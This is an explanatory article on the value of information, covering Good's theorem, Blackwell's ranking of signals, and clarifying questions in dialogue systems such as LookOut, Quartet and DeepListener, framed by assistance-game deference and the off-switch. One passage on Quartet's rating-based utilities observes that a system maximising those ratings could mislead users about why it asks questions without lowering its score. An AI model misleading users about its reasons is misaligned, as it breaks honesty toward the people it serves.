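# Value of information in clarifying questions and in assistance-game deference

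## What is the value of information, and when is it never negative?

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing now. An oil company can use it to judge whether a seismic survey is worth its price, and a medical expert system can use it to judge whether one more test is. Designers of dialogue systems adopted it to decide when a machine should ask a clarifying question, which settles what the user said, meant or wanted before the machine acts. More recently, AI safety researchers have applied the same reasoning to assistance games, cooperative games in which a human and an assistant share a reward function that only the human knows at the start. In these games, it supports the claim that an assistant that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to ask, and to accept being stopped.

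Suppose Alice is planning a trip, and her software assistant has found an expensive hotel. The assistant does not know whether she would enjoy the hotel or resent the price. It can book a room, do nothing, or ask her. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used this example in a 2019 book, and Neth (2025) returns to it in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* to examine whether such an assistant would let Alice overrule it. A designer of dialogue systems would call asking her a clarifying question. In an assistance game, asking her means deferring to her, where the assistant proposes the booking and then carries out whatever she decides, even if she decides to switch it off. In a case this simple, the arithmetic is the same under either description.

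### Choosing now and choosing after an answer

The calculation requires states, actions, utilities and a belief. The states are the ways the world might be. In this example, the hotel either suits Alice or does not. The actions are booking the hotel and doing nothing. Utility, written U(a), measures how good the result of action a is in a given state. Suppose booking is worth 20 if the hotel suits her and −30 if it does not, while doing nothing is worth 0 either way. The belief is the assistant's probability distribution over what it does not know. Here, the assistant assigns a 70% probability to the hotel suiting her.

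The expected utility of an action, E[U(a)], is its utility in each state weighted by the probability of that state. For booking this comes to 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5. Doing nothing scores 0. An assistant that maximises expected utility and has to choose now will therefore book, and the value of choosing now is

max over a of E[U(a)] = 5.

Now suppose the assistant asks first and Alice answers correctly. With 70% probability she approves and the booking yields 20. With 30% probability she declines, and the assistant does nothing, which yields 0. The expected value is now 14, compared with 5 for booking without asking, so the value of information is 14 − 5 = 9. All of that gain comes from avoiding the bad stays (0.3 × 30 = 9), because the assistant would have booked the good ones anyway.

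In general, write e for a possible answer. On hearing e, the assistant replaces its prior belief with a posterior by Bayes' rule: it multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of hearing e in that state, then rescales so that the total is one. It picks the best action under the posterior. Before asking, it cannot tell which answer will come, so it has to average over them:

value of information = [sum over e of P(e) × max over a of E[U(a) | e]] − max over a of E[U(a)].

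Alice's answer fully settled whether the hotel suits her, so the 9 is an expected value of perfect information (EVPI). No question about the hotel's suitability can be worth more than that. Decision analysts often describe perfect information as advice from a clairvoyant, an expert whose forecasts are always correct, as Gross does for engineering students in *Value of Information*.

Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* did much to popularize the clairvoyant. Howard imagined a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest sealed bid. The company knows neither what the job will cost it nor the lowest bid among its rivals. Suppose the cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (in millions, say), and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Without help, the company does best to bid 1.25, for an expected profit of about 0.281. If a clairvoyant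 reveals the cost, the expected profit rises to 0.292. If the clairvoyant reveals the rival bid instead, the company can bid just under it whenever it exceeds the expected cost of 0.5, and the expected profit doubles to 0.5625. Knowing the rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, though its range is only twice as wide. The value of resolving an uncertainty depends on how much better the company could bid if it knew the answer, and the size of the uncertainty is a poor guide to that.

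None of these figures includes the price of asking. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, a paper they first presented in 1991, keep the two apart: the value of information is the most that a decision-maker would pay for an observation, and the net value is what remains after subtracting its cost. If interrupting Alice costs 2, asking her has a net value of 7. If she is asleep and waking her costs 12, the assistant should just book. (Plain subtraction works only when adding a fixed sum to every outcome of a gamble raises the worth of the gamble by that same sum. Heckerman and colleagues assume as much, and the assumption holds for anyone who cares only about expected money.)

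### Good's theorem

The gross value of a question is never negative under conditions that the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1967, though its net value can easily be negative. The agent must maximise expected utility, learning must be free and leave the agent's options unchanged, and the agent must be certain that it will update its belief correctly and then choose the best action. Under these conditions, the agent never expects to do worse by learning before it chooses.

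The proof takes a few lines. Call a* the action that the agent would choose now. Whatever answer e arrives, a* is still available, so the best action after e is at least as good as a* under the posterior:

max over a of E[U(a) | e] ≥ E[U(a*) | e].

We now average both sides over the answers, weighting each answer by its probability P(e). The left side becomes the value of choosing after the answer. The right side becomes E[U(a*)], the value of choosing now, because averaging the conditional expectations over every possible answer gives the unconditional expectation. The left side minus the right side is the value of information, so it is at least zero. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) lays out Good's version step by step. Good used sums over hypotheses and outcomes, but his argument also relies on the fact that an average of maxima is at least as large as the maximum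 of the averages.

The two sides of the inequality are equal when a* is still among the best actions after every possible answer, so a question has zero value when no answer would change the choice. With two states and two actions, Heckerman and colleagues show that the agent should act only if the probability of the favourable state exceeds C/(C + B), where C is the loss from acting wrongly and B is the benefit from acting rightly. For the hotel, this threshold is 30/(30 + 20) = 0.6. The assistant starts at 0.7, so a question can have value only if at least one answer would bring its belief below 0.6.

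*The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) introduces the subject with a graph that explains this. In the hotel example, the graph shows the expected utility of the best action against the probability p that the hotel suits Alice. It is flat at zero up to p = 0.6 and then climbs in a straight line to 20 at p = 1. Any such graph is convex (it never bends downward), because it is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, one for each action. A question replaces the single belief 0.7 with a spread of possible posteriors, which must average 0.7, since an agent that expected to become more confident on balance should be more confident already. On a convex graph, the average height over a spread of points is never below the height at their mean, and it is strictly higher only if the spread reaches across a bend.

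In Neth's account, information is free only if there is no fee and learning it changes only the agent's belief, leaving its options and utility function alone. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure, which uses it up. Skyrms also explains that the agent must be certain beforehand that it will update correctly and choose well, even if it will in fact do both. When one of these conditions fails, a reasonable agent may turn down information even when there is no fee.

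The guarantee holds only in expectation, under the agent's own beliefs. An agent can ask a sensible question, get an unlucky answer and end up worse off than if it had not asked.

Frank Ramsey reached the result before Good, who did not claim much originality for it. Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why anyone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each correctly states what its own evidence supports. John Maynard Keynes had raised much the same puzzle in 1921 and admitted that it perplexed him. Ramsey, who died in January 1930, had worked out an answer in two manuscript pages headed "Weight, or the Value of Knowledge", which went unnoticed until Skyrms found them in 1986 and were published in 1990. Ramsey drew the convex curve and, as Skyrms points out, went beyond the simple case in which an experiment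 settles the question. He found that an observation that only shifts the probability of the thing one cares about also has positive value, unless it is irrelevant.

The earliest published version that Torsell identifies is by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, in 1931. Hosiasson compared two gamblers facing the same long series of bets, one of whom gets a closer description of each event. Torsell's illustration is a bag of coins that are fair on average, though the red ones land heads 80% of the time and the blue ones 30%. The gambler who sees the colour before each toss can switch bets, but can always make the same bet as the other gambler. Good's proof, published 36 years later, uses the same central idea. Hosiasson's version lacks generality because it concerns one structured betting problem and relies on assumptions about frequencies that it probably does not need.

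The result reappeared several times after Hosiasson. Leonard Savage proved a form of it in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer covered the value of sample information in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which Good acknowledged as an influence. Ronald Howard introduced his clairvoyant in 1966, and Good published his note a year later. Good observed that seventeen distinguished philosophers of science had discussed Ayer's puzzle without noticing that it was a question about rational choice.

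### Noisy signals

Unlike a clairvoyant, a person may misread the question, reply in haste, or guess. An answer that depends on the truth but is sometimes wrong is a noisy signal, and Good's theorem covers it as long as the agent knows how noisy it is.

Suppose Alice is on a plane and the assistant can ask only a colleague, who judges her taste correctly 80% of the time, whether or not she would like the hotel. The colleague will say yes with probability 0.62, which raises the assistant's belief that she would like it from 0.70 to about 0.90. A no lowers that belief to about 0.37, below the threshold, so the assistant does not book the hotel. The expected value of choosing after hearing the answer is 9.4, so asking the colleague is worth 4.4, a little under half the EVPI. In 14% of trips, however, the colleague says no to a hotel that Alice would have liked, and the assistant would have done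 better not to ask.

If a colleague is right only 60% of the time, a no lowers the belief to about 0.61. This is above the 0.6 threshold for booking, so the assistant books regardless and the value of asking is exactly zero. The answer still has a positive information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits, whether or not it changes any decision. For these stakes and this prior, asking starts to have value at an accuracy of about 61%.

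Whether one signal is better than another therefore seems to depend on the decision. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell introduced a way of ranking signals that does not depend on the decision. It rests on what is now called garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if we can produce it from the other by adding noise that has nothing to do with the state. For example, if we reverse one in three of the 80% colleague's answers at random, the resulting answers are right 60% of the time, just like the weaker colleague's.

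Blackwell's theorem is that one signal is at least as valuable as a second in every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first, meaning that it can be produced by adding random noise to the first. One direction is easy to prove, because anyone who has the first signal could add the noise themselves, so it cannot be worth less than the second. The harder direction is that if the first signal is at least as valuable in every decision problem, the second must be a garbling of it. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and gives a new proof that removes the restriction.

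This guarantee often does not apply, because many pairs of signals cannot be ranked at all, as Kim and Obara (2024) stress in *Weighted Garbling*. One of their examples can be adapted to the hotel case. Suppose Alice can answer from the plane, always correctly, but only half of her replies get through. Messaging her is then worth half the EVPI, or 4.5, compared with 4.4 for asking the 80% colleague. If a bad stay loses 20 instead of 30 and the assistant starts out 50% confident that the stay will be good, messaging Alice is worth 5 and asking the colleague is worth 6. Neither source is a garbling of the other, and which one to consult depends on the payoffs and the assistant's initial belief.

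Kim and Obara's remedy is a looser ranking, in which the better signal must deliver at least a fixed fraction of the other's value in every decision problem. By their method, that fraction is five-sixths for patchy messages from Alice compared with the colleague. The second set of stakes, where Alice's messages are worth 5 and the colleague 6, is therefore a worst case for Alice's messages. For a designer who does not know in advance which decisions an assistant will face, such a bound may well be more useful than Blackwell's ranking, which does not order the two signals.

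### A formula for two actions

The hotel had only two states. Often the unknown is a quantity that could take any value, and for one common case Schlaifer found a closed formula in 1959, which Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, reviews and extends. There are two actions. One is safe and worth 0. The other is worth an unknown amount x, and the agent's belief about x is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Then

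EVPI = s[φ(c) − cΦ(−c)], with c = |m|/s.

Here φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c, and Φ(−c) is the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below −c. c is the gap between the two actions' expected values, in units of the agent's uncertainty.

Suppose m is positive, so the agent takes the risky action without further information. Perfect information changes that choice only when x is negative, and it then avoids a loss of −x. The EVPI is therefore the average loss avoided, counting −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. Integrating over the bell curve gives sφ(c) − mΦ(−c), which is the EVPI formula. When m is negative, the same argument applies with missed gains in place of losses.

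In Bickel's example, an oil company is considering drilling a well. It expects the well to be worth $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million and a 31% chance of losing money. Not drilling is worth $0. Here c = 0.5, φ(0.5) ≈ 0.352 and Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.309, so the EVPI is 20 × (0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309), or about $3.96 million.

The company can buy a seismic survey for $2 million, and its geophysicist thinks the results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value of the well. After the survey, the company will act on its revised estimate of the well's value. Beforehand, that estimate follows a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.5 × 20 = 10. Putting s = 10 into the formula gives c = 1 and a value of about $0.83 million, so a company that cares only about expected money should drill without the survey. Bickel describes two tempting mistakes: concluding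 that the survey must be worth buying because the EVPI is well above $2 million, and concluding that the company should be indifferent because a survey half as good as perfect information is worth about $2 million.

Bickel also asks how much a better survey would be worth. By the formula, raising the correlation by a quarter, to 0.625, increases the value by about 80%, to about $1.5 million, which is still less than the survey's price. When one action is already ahead, a signal's value falls faster than its accuracy, because weak signals so rarely change the decision. If the well's expected value were zero, neither action would be ahead, the EVPI would be at its peak of about 0.4 times the standard deviation, and a survey with correlation 0.5 would be worth exactly half the EVPI. A well with the same standard deviation but an expected value of $40 million has an EVPI of only about $0.17 million.

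Patterns like these do not always hold, and Bickel lists several plausible generalisations that other researchers have refuted by counterexample. More uncertainty does not always make information more valuable, and neither does having more actions to choose from. Risk aversion has no consistent effect either, though it raises the EVPI of this well to $4.90 million.

### Several questions in a row

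The analysis so far assumes that the agent asks one question and then acts. Heckerman and colleagues call this kind of calculation myopic and warn that it can stop an inquiry too early, because two tests together may justify their cost even when neither does alone.

For example, asking one of the 60% colleagues is worth nothing, but asking two whose mistakes are independent is worth 1.0, because both may say no. Two noes lower the assistant's belief to about 0.51, which is below the threshold, so it does not book. An assistant that valued one question at a time would conclude that the colleagues were useless and never reach the second. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give the intuition that an agent may need several observations to convince itself to change its action. Information about separate unknowns can also be worth more together. In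 Howard's tender, knowing both the cost and the rival bid is worth about 0.302, slightly more than the 0.292 sum of their separate values.

*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) gives a starker example. An agent must pick one of two items. One is known to be worth 1. The other's value is uncertain, with a mean of 0, and measurements of it are very noisy. A single measurement is worth less than its cost, so an algorithm that looks one step ahead takes the known item without measuring. But several measurements of the uncertain item in a row have positive net value. The value gained per measurement rises up to the third measurement and then falls.

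Krause and Guestrin prove that the value of information does not always have diminishing returns, even in very simple probabilistic models. This makes it harder to design a system that asks questions. Many other measures of what an observation contributes do have diminishing returns, meaning that each new observation helps less the more one already has. With those measures, always making the best next observation is certain to achieve at least about 63% of the best possible result, but that guarantee does not hold for the value of information. Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible sequences of tests grows exponentially with the number of tests. Krause and Guestrin also show that merely computing the value of a set of observations is intractable in general.

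Heckerman and colleagues proposed a compromise for cases where no single test has a positive net value. Their method ranks the tests by net value, then evaluates the top two together, the top three, and so on, and continues testing if any of these sets has a positive net value. It is less clear how much looking only one step ahead matters in practice. They knew of little research on the question, and one of the few studies they cited, by Gorry in 1968, found that looking one step ahead did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease.

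## How did dialogue systems come to weigh a question against its cost?

People in conversation decide many times a minute whether to ask a question or carry on, and psychologists described how they do it before engineers turned it into a formula. In the 1980s Herbert Clark and colleagues studied grounding, the process by which speakers and listeners make sure they have understood each other. People aim to understand each other well enough for current purposes rather than perfectly, and a nod or an "uh huh" is often enough evidence that they have.

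In *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding*, Paek and Horvitz (1999) treat grounding as a decision problem. A listener who misses a word can ask for it again, which takes a second or two. Guessing takes no extra time at first, but a wrong guess may force both people to go back and correct it later. Whether a mishearing deserves a question can therefore depend on the conversation. A pharmacist taking down a dose should check a number that a friend listening to an anecdote could let pass. Clark also held that the two people try to keep their combined effort low. This helps explain why "Sorry, the shuttle?" is usually a better question than "Sorry?", since it tells the speaker which word the listener heard.

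In the early 2000s the computational linguist Matthew Purver studied clarification requests in transcripts of human conversation. He classified them by form, often just a fragment of what the other person said, and by the kind of problem that prompted them, such as a word the listener did not catch or a name the listener could not place.

### When to act, ask or do nothing

Eric Horvitz, who had worked with Heckerman on computing the value of information, turned the trade-off into a simple rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He illustrated it with LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that helped people schedule meetings. When a user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to make an appointment or see the calendar. Horvitz had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.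 LookOut could then start filling in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted help, or do nothing.

Each of these three options has one utility if the user has the goal and another if the user does not. On a graph like the earlier one for the hotel, with p now the probability that the user has the goal, each option's expected utility is a straight line, and the highest line marks the best choice. Doing nothing is best when p is low, and acting is best when p is high. Asking is usually less annoying than an unwanted action and less helpful than a wanted one, so its line is flatter than the line for acting and may be the highest for middle values of p. If so, one threshold separates doing nothing from asking, and another separates asking from acting.

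In the hotel example, let p be the probability that Alice wants the booking. Suppose she answers correctly and interrupting her lowers the payoff by 2.

| Option | Alice wants the booking | Alice does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 20 | −30 |
| Ask first | 18 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Asking beats doing nothing when 18p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.1. Booking beats asking when 20p − 30(1 − p) > 18p − 2(1 − p), or p > 28/30, which is about 0.933. The assistant should therefore do nothing below 0.1, ask between 0.1 and 0.933, and book above that. At its starting belief of 0.7, it should ask, because asking has an expected utility of 12 and booking has 5. The difference is the net value of 7 from the earlier calculation. The net value of asking falls to zero at the two thresholds.

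If the assistant cannot ask, there is a single threshold at 0.6. If it can ask at low cost, there are two thresholds, far apart on either side of 0.6, and it should ask only between them. The thresholds move closer together as the cost rises. If interrupting Alice costs 6, they are 0.3 and 0.8. At a cost of 12, they meet at 0.6 and asking is never strictly the best option.

Horvitz's version is slightly more general than this, because the designer directly assesses the utility of asking and does not have to derive it from a model of the possible answers. An unneeded question can therefore carry a larger penalty than a needed one. The rule also takes very little computation, since the system only has to compare one probability with two numbers.

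The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action does more harm, so the system should require a higher probability before it acts. It should act on a lower probability when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. A large screen also lowers the threshold, because an unwanted calendar window covers less of the user's work. Timing also affects how disruptive an interruption is. Horvitz found that people spent more time on longer emails before they were ready for help, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them.

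Users could change LookOut's default utilities or set the two thresholds directly, and Horvitz points out that anyone who sets the thresholds is implicitly choosing utilities. For example, if a question bothers Alice equally whether or not she wants the booking, an acting threshold of 95% implies that an unwanted booking bothers her 20 times as much as a question.

### Choosing what to ask

A system that has good reason to ask something still has to select a question. If a visitor was talking to somebody else, for instance, asking "Did you want a shuttle?" is no help. Paek and Horvitz, in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, a paper from 2000, describe an architecture called Quartet that distinguishes four levels at which understanding can fail, adapted from Clark's work:

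- At the channel level, the listener has to be paying attention to the speaker.
- At the signal level, the listener has to identify the words.
- At the intention level, the listener has to recognise what the speaker means by them.
- At the conversation level, the listener has to take up the joint activity that the speaker is proposing. A visitor who tells a receptionist "I have to go to the North Campus" may be proposing that the receptionist call a shuttle.

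Success at one level is evidence of success at every level below it. A sensible reply to a question, for example, is good evidence that the other person heard it.

Quartet uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables and the probabilistic links between them, to estimate whether and where communication has failed. From evidence such as where the user is looking, the speech recogniser's confidence score, and how well the sentence parses, it computes the probability that nothing has failed and the probability of a failure at each of the four levels. It then compares the expected utilities of the available responses, which include carrying out the request, asking the user to repeat it, confirming a guess, and ignoring speech not meant for the system.

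Paek and Horvitz tried this on the Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype for the front desks at Microsoft's headquarters. In one example, a visitor asks whether to call a friend on the third floor or let the system do it, but the speech recogniser garbles the words. The system's best guess is that the visitor wants directions, but it gives this a probability of only about one half. The most likely source of the trouble is the signal level, so asking the visitor to repeat the request has the highest expected utility. The system apologises that it may not have heard properly, so the visitor knows to speak more clearly rather than rephrase.

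Quartet then refines the chosen response by computing the value of information for each thing it could observe next. In the 1999 version of the receptionist, a visitor restarts a sentence twice before asking how to get to building 25. The two leading guesses, that the visitor wants a shuttle or wants directions, are almost equally likely. The calculation favours finding out whether the request has to do with the word "directions", so the receptionist asks, "Did you want directions?"

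The system weighs this value against a cost that depends on the kind of observation. Using the camera takes only computing time. A question about a particular word has a fairly low cost, while a question about a broad concept such as transportation has a high one because it may sound odd. The cost also rises with each further question about the same request, perhaps exponentially. Quartet looks only one observation ahead, and Paek and Horvitz cite Gorry's 1968 work on medical diagnosis to support this shortcut.

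When Quartet chooses between asking for a repeat and carrying out a request, it uses utilities that people have assessed for each response in each situation. It does not calculate the value of a repeat from the answers the user might give, so value of information has a limited role here.

Some of these utilities came from a questionnaire at Stanford University, in which 104 people imagined that a receptionist had failed to understand them and rated various replies. They clearly preferred being asked to repeat themselves to being asked for more information. Paek and Horvitz suggest that a request for more information implies a failure of understanding at a higher level, which takes more effort to repair. They conclude that when the system is unsure what the user means, it may do better to pretend that it did not hear. The ratings measured how people felt about each reply and included no penalty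 for misleading them, so a system that maximised those ratings could mislead people about why it was asking without lowering its score.

### DeepListener, turn by turn

Horvitz and Paek applied the same approach to a narrower problem in DeepListener (2000). LookOut could offer its help aloud, and DeepListener had to work out whether the user had accepted, declined, hesitated, or said nothing to it. *Harnessing Models of Users' Goals to Mediate Clarification Dialog* describes a utility table with 25 entries, one for each combination of five actions and five situations. Developers or users could set the entries by moving sliders between the worst outcome and the best.

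In one demonstration, LookOut has just offered its help while people are talking in the background. The talk pauses briefly and the microphone picks up a "yeah". DeepListener computes that the word was most probably meant for someone else. Showing the user this uncertainty has the highest expected utility, so the animated character looks confused and a thought bubble appears with the words "Was that meant for me?"

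On the second turn the user gives a muffled "yes". The recogniser returns "yes" with low confidence and "yeah" with medium confidence. The user's most likely intention is now to have the service, but asking them to repeat the answer still has a higher expected utility than going ahead. On the third turn the user says "sure", and DeepListener carries out the service.

The second turn shows why a system should not simply act on its most probable interpretation. Suppose the hotel assistant hears a muffled yes from Alice, which is four times as likely if she wants the booking as if she does not. Its belief that she wants it rises from 0.70 to about 0.90, still short of the 0.933 it needs to book. Booking now has an expected loss of about 2.9 from a bad stay, while getting a clear repetition has a loss of only 2, so the assistant should ask her again.

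DeepListener also combines evidence across turns. In another session, a user about four feet from a laptop microphone in a noisy room says "ummm" and then "okay", and repeats the acceptance with a "yes" when DeepListener asks. The recogniser has low confidence in each acceptance, but together they are enough for the system to act. With the hotel numbers, a second muffled yes from Alice would raise the assistant's belief to about 0.97 if errors in hearing the two answers were independent.

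Horvitz and Paek reported that using DeepListener felt like talking to someone who was hard of hearing but keen to understand. Their evidence came from demonstrations, and they were still working on systematic tests comparing its performance with that of an ordinary voice-command system. The demonstrations therefore illustrate the method but don't show that it helped users.

### From a rule for one step to a plan

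All of these systems were myopic, choosing only the best next move. DeepListener accounted for the longer run separately, with a measure of the user's frustration that grew with each turn and eventually made it worthwhile to stop and discuss what was going wrong. Other researchers included future turns in the calculation itself by modelling dialogue as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent makes a series of choices and must infer the hidden part of the state.

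In a dialogue POMDP the hidden state includes what the user wants. The actions include questions as well as services. After each action the system receives an observation, such as the recogniser's report of what the user said, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. A reward function gives the immediate value of each action in each state, so a question typically has a small negative reward and a wrong action a large one. The value of having belief b is

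V(b) = max over a of [R(b, a) + γ × sum over o of P(o | b, a) × V(b′)].

Here R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward of action a, o is a possible observation, b′ is the updated belief after a and o, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for slightly less. A question's benefit comes entirely from the second term, through the better decisions the answer makes possible. If the system could ask only one question before acting, and later rewards counted in full, the advantage of asking over acting immediately would equal the net value of information.

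Suppose Alice is on a very bad line, and the assistant hears her yes or no correctly only 60% of the time, with independent errors. Each question costs 0.6. As with the 60% colleagues in the earlier example, a single answer cannot change the decision to book, so an assistant that looks one step ahead does not ask. Always asking twice would cost 1.2 for a benefit of 1.0. But the assistant can ask once, book if it hears a yes, and ask again only if it hears a no. It hears a no the first time with probability 0.46, so this plan costs 1.46 × 0.6, or about 0.88 on average. The benefit is still 1.0, because all of it comes from not booking after two noes. The plan therefore has a small net gain of about 0.12, which neither of the simpler methods would find.

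Roy, Pineau and Thrun (2000), in *Spoken Dialog Management for Robots*, helped introduce this approach. Earlier researchers had used ordinary Markov decision processes, which plan ahead but assume that the system knows the current state, so they cope badly with noisy or ambiguous speech. Roy and colleagues treated the user's intention as a hidden state. Under the same noisy conditions, their dialogue manager made fewer mistakes than an ordinary one. It also adjusted its behaviour automatically as speech recognition got worse, without a separate rule for how often to check what the user meant.

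Jason Williams and Steve Young did much to develop the approach over the following decade. It suits speech well because recognition errors are everywhere and no system can detect them reliably (Williams, 2010, *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*). Williams reports that early work on "toy" systems confirmed the benefits, but that applying the method straightforwardly ran into difficulties. One is computation, because the belief is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are states, and the system needs a good action for every point it might reach. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) describes exact solutions as intractable.

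The estimates a POMDP manager needs are also hard to obtain. They cover what users want, what they say when they want it, and how the recogniser distorts their words. Doshi and Roy, in *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management*, note that designers find it hard to specify these many parameters from knowledge of the domain. Wrong estimates make the planning worse. In the example of the bad line, an assistant designed for 60% accuracy when the true figure was different could easily ask too many questions or too few.

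### What an answer is worth

Linguists had meanwhile arrived at the value of information by trying to explain what counts as an answer. In *Questioning to Resolve Decision Problems*, van Rooy (2003; now spelled van Rooij) argues that people ask questions because the answers help them decide what to do, and that this helps to explain what a question means. Suppose someone asks where they can buy coffee. A thirsty tourist needs to hear about one nearby café, while an inspector who has to visit every café needs the full list. Only the asker's decision problem determines whether "there's one on the corner" is a complete answer, since both ask the question in the same words. Van Rooy points out that a theory that equates a question's meaning with a fixed set of complete answers has trouble with this.

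Statistical decision theory then gives a value to each answer and each question. An answer's value is the expected utility of the best action after hearing it minus that of the best action before. In the hotel example, a yes from Alice raises the best action's expected utility from 5 to 20, so it is worth 15, while a no lowers it to 0 and is worth −5. The question's value is the probability-weighted average of these, 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 5 = 9, the same value of information as before.

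The negative score for a no is odd, since the no is the only answer that changes what the assistant does. An alternative measure compares the best action after the answer with the action the assistant would otherwise have taken. A yes is then worth nothing, because the assistant would have booked anyway, and a no is worth 30, because it prevents a bad stay. The average is again 9. Both measures always give a question the same value, but they differ in which answers they count as useful.

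Van Rooij argues that people ask questions to resolve decision problems, so a measure of a question's value should in general include utilities, which a ranking by information gain alone leaves out. Linguists who built on this work also modeled the other speaker's choices, treating question and answer as a game between an inquirer and an expert.

### Learning which questions are useful

By 2018 researchers could try to learn from data both the likely answers to a question and how useful those answers would be. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, used posts from three StackExchange technical help forums, where people often ask for missing details before offering a solution. If somebody needs help with a setting in the Ubuntu operating system, asking which version they have is likely to produce a useful answer, while asking the make of their wifi card is not. Asking whether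 they have one exact version is also a poor choice, because a "no" leaves most of the possibilities open.

Rao and Daumé collected 77,097 examples, each consisting of a post, a clarifying question that someone asked about it, and the author's answer or subsequent edit. For a new post, their system finds ten similar posts and takes the questions and answers from those as candidates. It scores each question q about a post p as

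score of q = sum over a of P(a | p, q) × U(p + a),

where neural networks estimate both how likely answer a is and how useful the post would be with a added.

They call this score an EVPI, but unlike the EVPI used in decision analysis, it does not subtract the value of the post as it stands. This does not change the ranking of questions about the same post, but it means the score cannot show whether any of them is worth asking. The score also takes no maximum over actions, because the system has no decision to make. U measures how complete the post is, so an answer can score well even if it would not change anyone's advice.

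The way the system learns U takes it further from decision theory. Training treats a post's original question and answer as useful and the nine others as useless, although Rao and Daumé acknowledge that some of the nine would also have been good questions. The score therefore partly measures how closely a question resembles the ones people happened to ask. The model also worked better when U depended on the question as well as the answer, whereas in decision theory a question's wording has no value of its own once the answer has conveyed the same information.

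To test the rankings, ten experts judged the candidate questions for 500 posts, with two experts for each post. They seldom agreed on the best question, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on which questions were acceptable was much higher, at 0.58, and about 85% of the posts had more than two questions that both experts accepted. The model beat the baselines that Rao and Daumé compared it with on these judgements. That result is mainly of historical interest because language models can now write their own questions, but the low agreement on the best question matters for any test that treats one question as the right one.

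### Uncertain goals and fixed utilities

These dialogue systems model uncertainty about the user's words and goals, such as whether a "yeah" was meant for DeepListener or whether a visitor to the Bayesian Receptionist wants a shuttle or directions. But their utilities are set before the conversation starts. LookOut and DeepListener use default or hand-set values, and a standard dialogue POMDP uses a reward function supplied by the designer. Rao and Daumé's system learns its utility function from data but does not revise it based on what a particular user says.

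Some of the utilities vary during a conversation. Quartet lowers the utility of each successive question, and after the user has corrected it several times, it can also lower the utility of assuming that it knows the user's goal. It bases these adjustments on its record of the conversation and does not estimate how much the user minds each outcome. *Spoken language interaction with model uncertainty* goes further than most of this work by addressing uncertainty about the model of the user as well as about the user's intentions.

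Fixing the utilities limits what a question can achieve. Suppose an unwanted booking would be a loss of 60 for Alice, but the assistant's table says 30. The threshold for booking without asking should then be about 0.967, but the assistant uses 0.933. If it is 95% sure that she wants the hotel, it books when it should have asked. Asking "Shall I book it?" more often would not correct the table, because her answer changes only the probability that she wants the booking. She would have to change the setting herself, as LookOut's users could. A designer could instead treat the size of the loss as another unknown, give the assistant a belief about it, and compute the value of asking about it in the same way.

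## How do active learning and preference elicitation choose what to ask?

To learn Alice's utilities, an assistant could ask her about any of them, but she will not answer hundreds of questions. Two fields have studied how to choose which ones to ask. In active learning, a program learns to predict something, such as whether a voice message is urgent, and picks which examples a person should label for it. In preference elicitation, a program asks questions to learn a person's utilities well enough to make or recommend a decision.

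Active learning and preference elicitation have scored questions either by information gain or by the expected improvement in later decisions minus the cost of asking.

### Bits and decisions

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed scoring an experiment by its information gain, using Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, entropy. The entropy of a belief that gives probability p to each state is

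H = −sum over states of p × log₂ p,

so eight equally likely states have an entropy of 3 bits. The information gain is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior. Lindley had in mind experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions. David MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) applied the idea to machine learning, with three versions that differ in what the learner wants information about. All three assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner is considering, which MacKay thought might be their main weakness.

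Suppose an assistant is choosing a dish for a guest. The guest's favourite colour is equally likely to be any of eight, so asking about it yields 3 bits of information. The answer is worth nothing, though, because the choice of dish doesn't depend on the colour. The guest also has a 1% chance of having a nut allergy. Asking about that yields only about 0.08 bits, because the assistant is already nearly sure of the answer.

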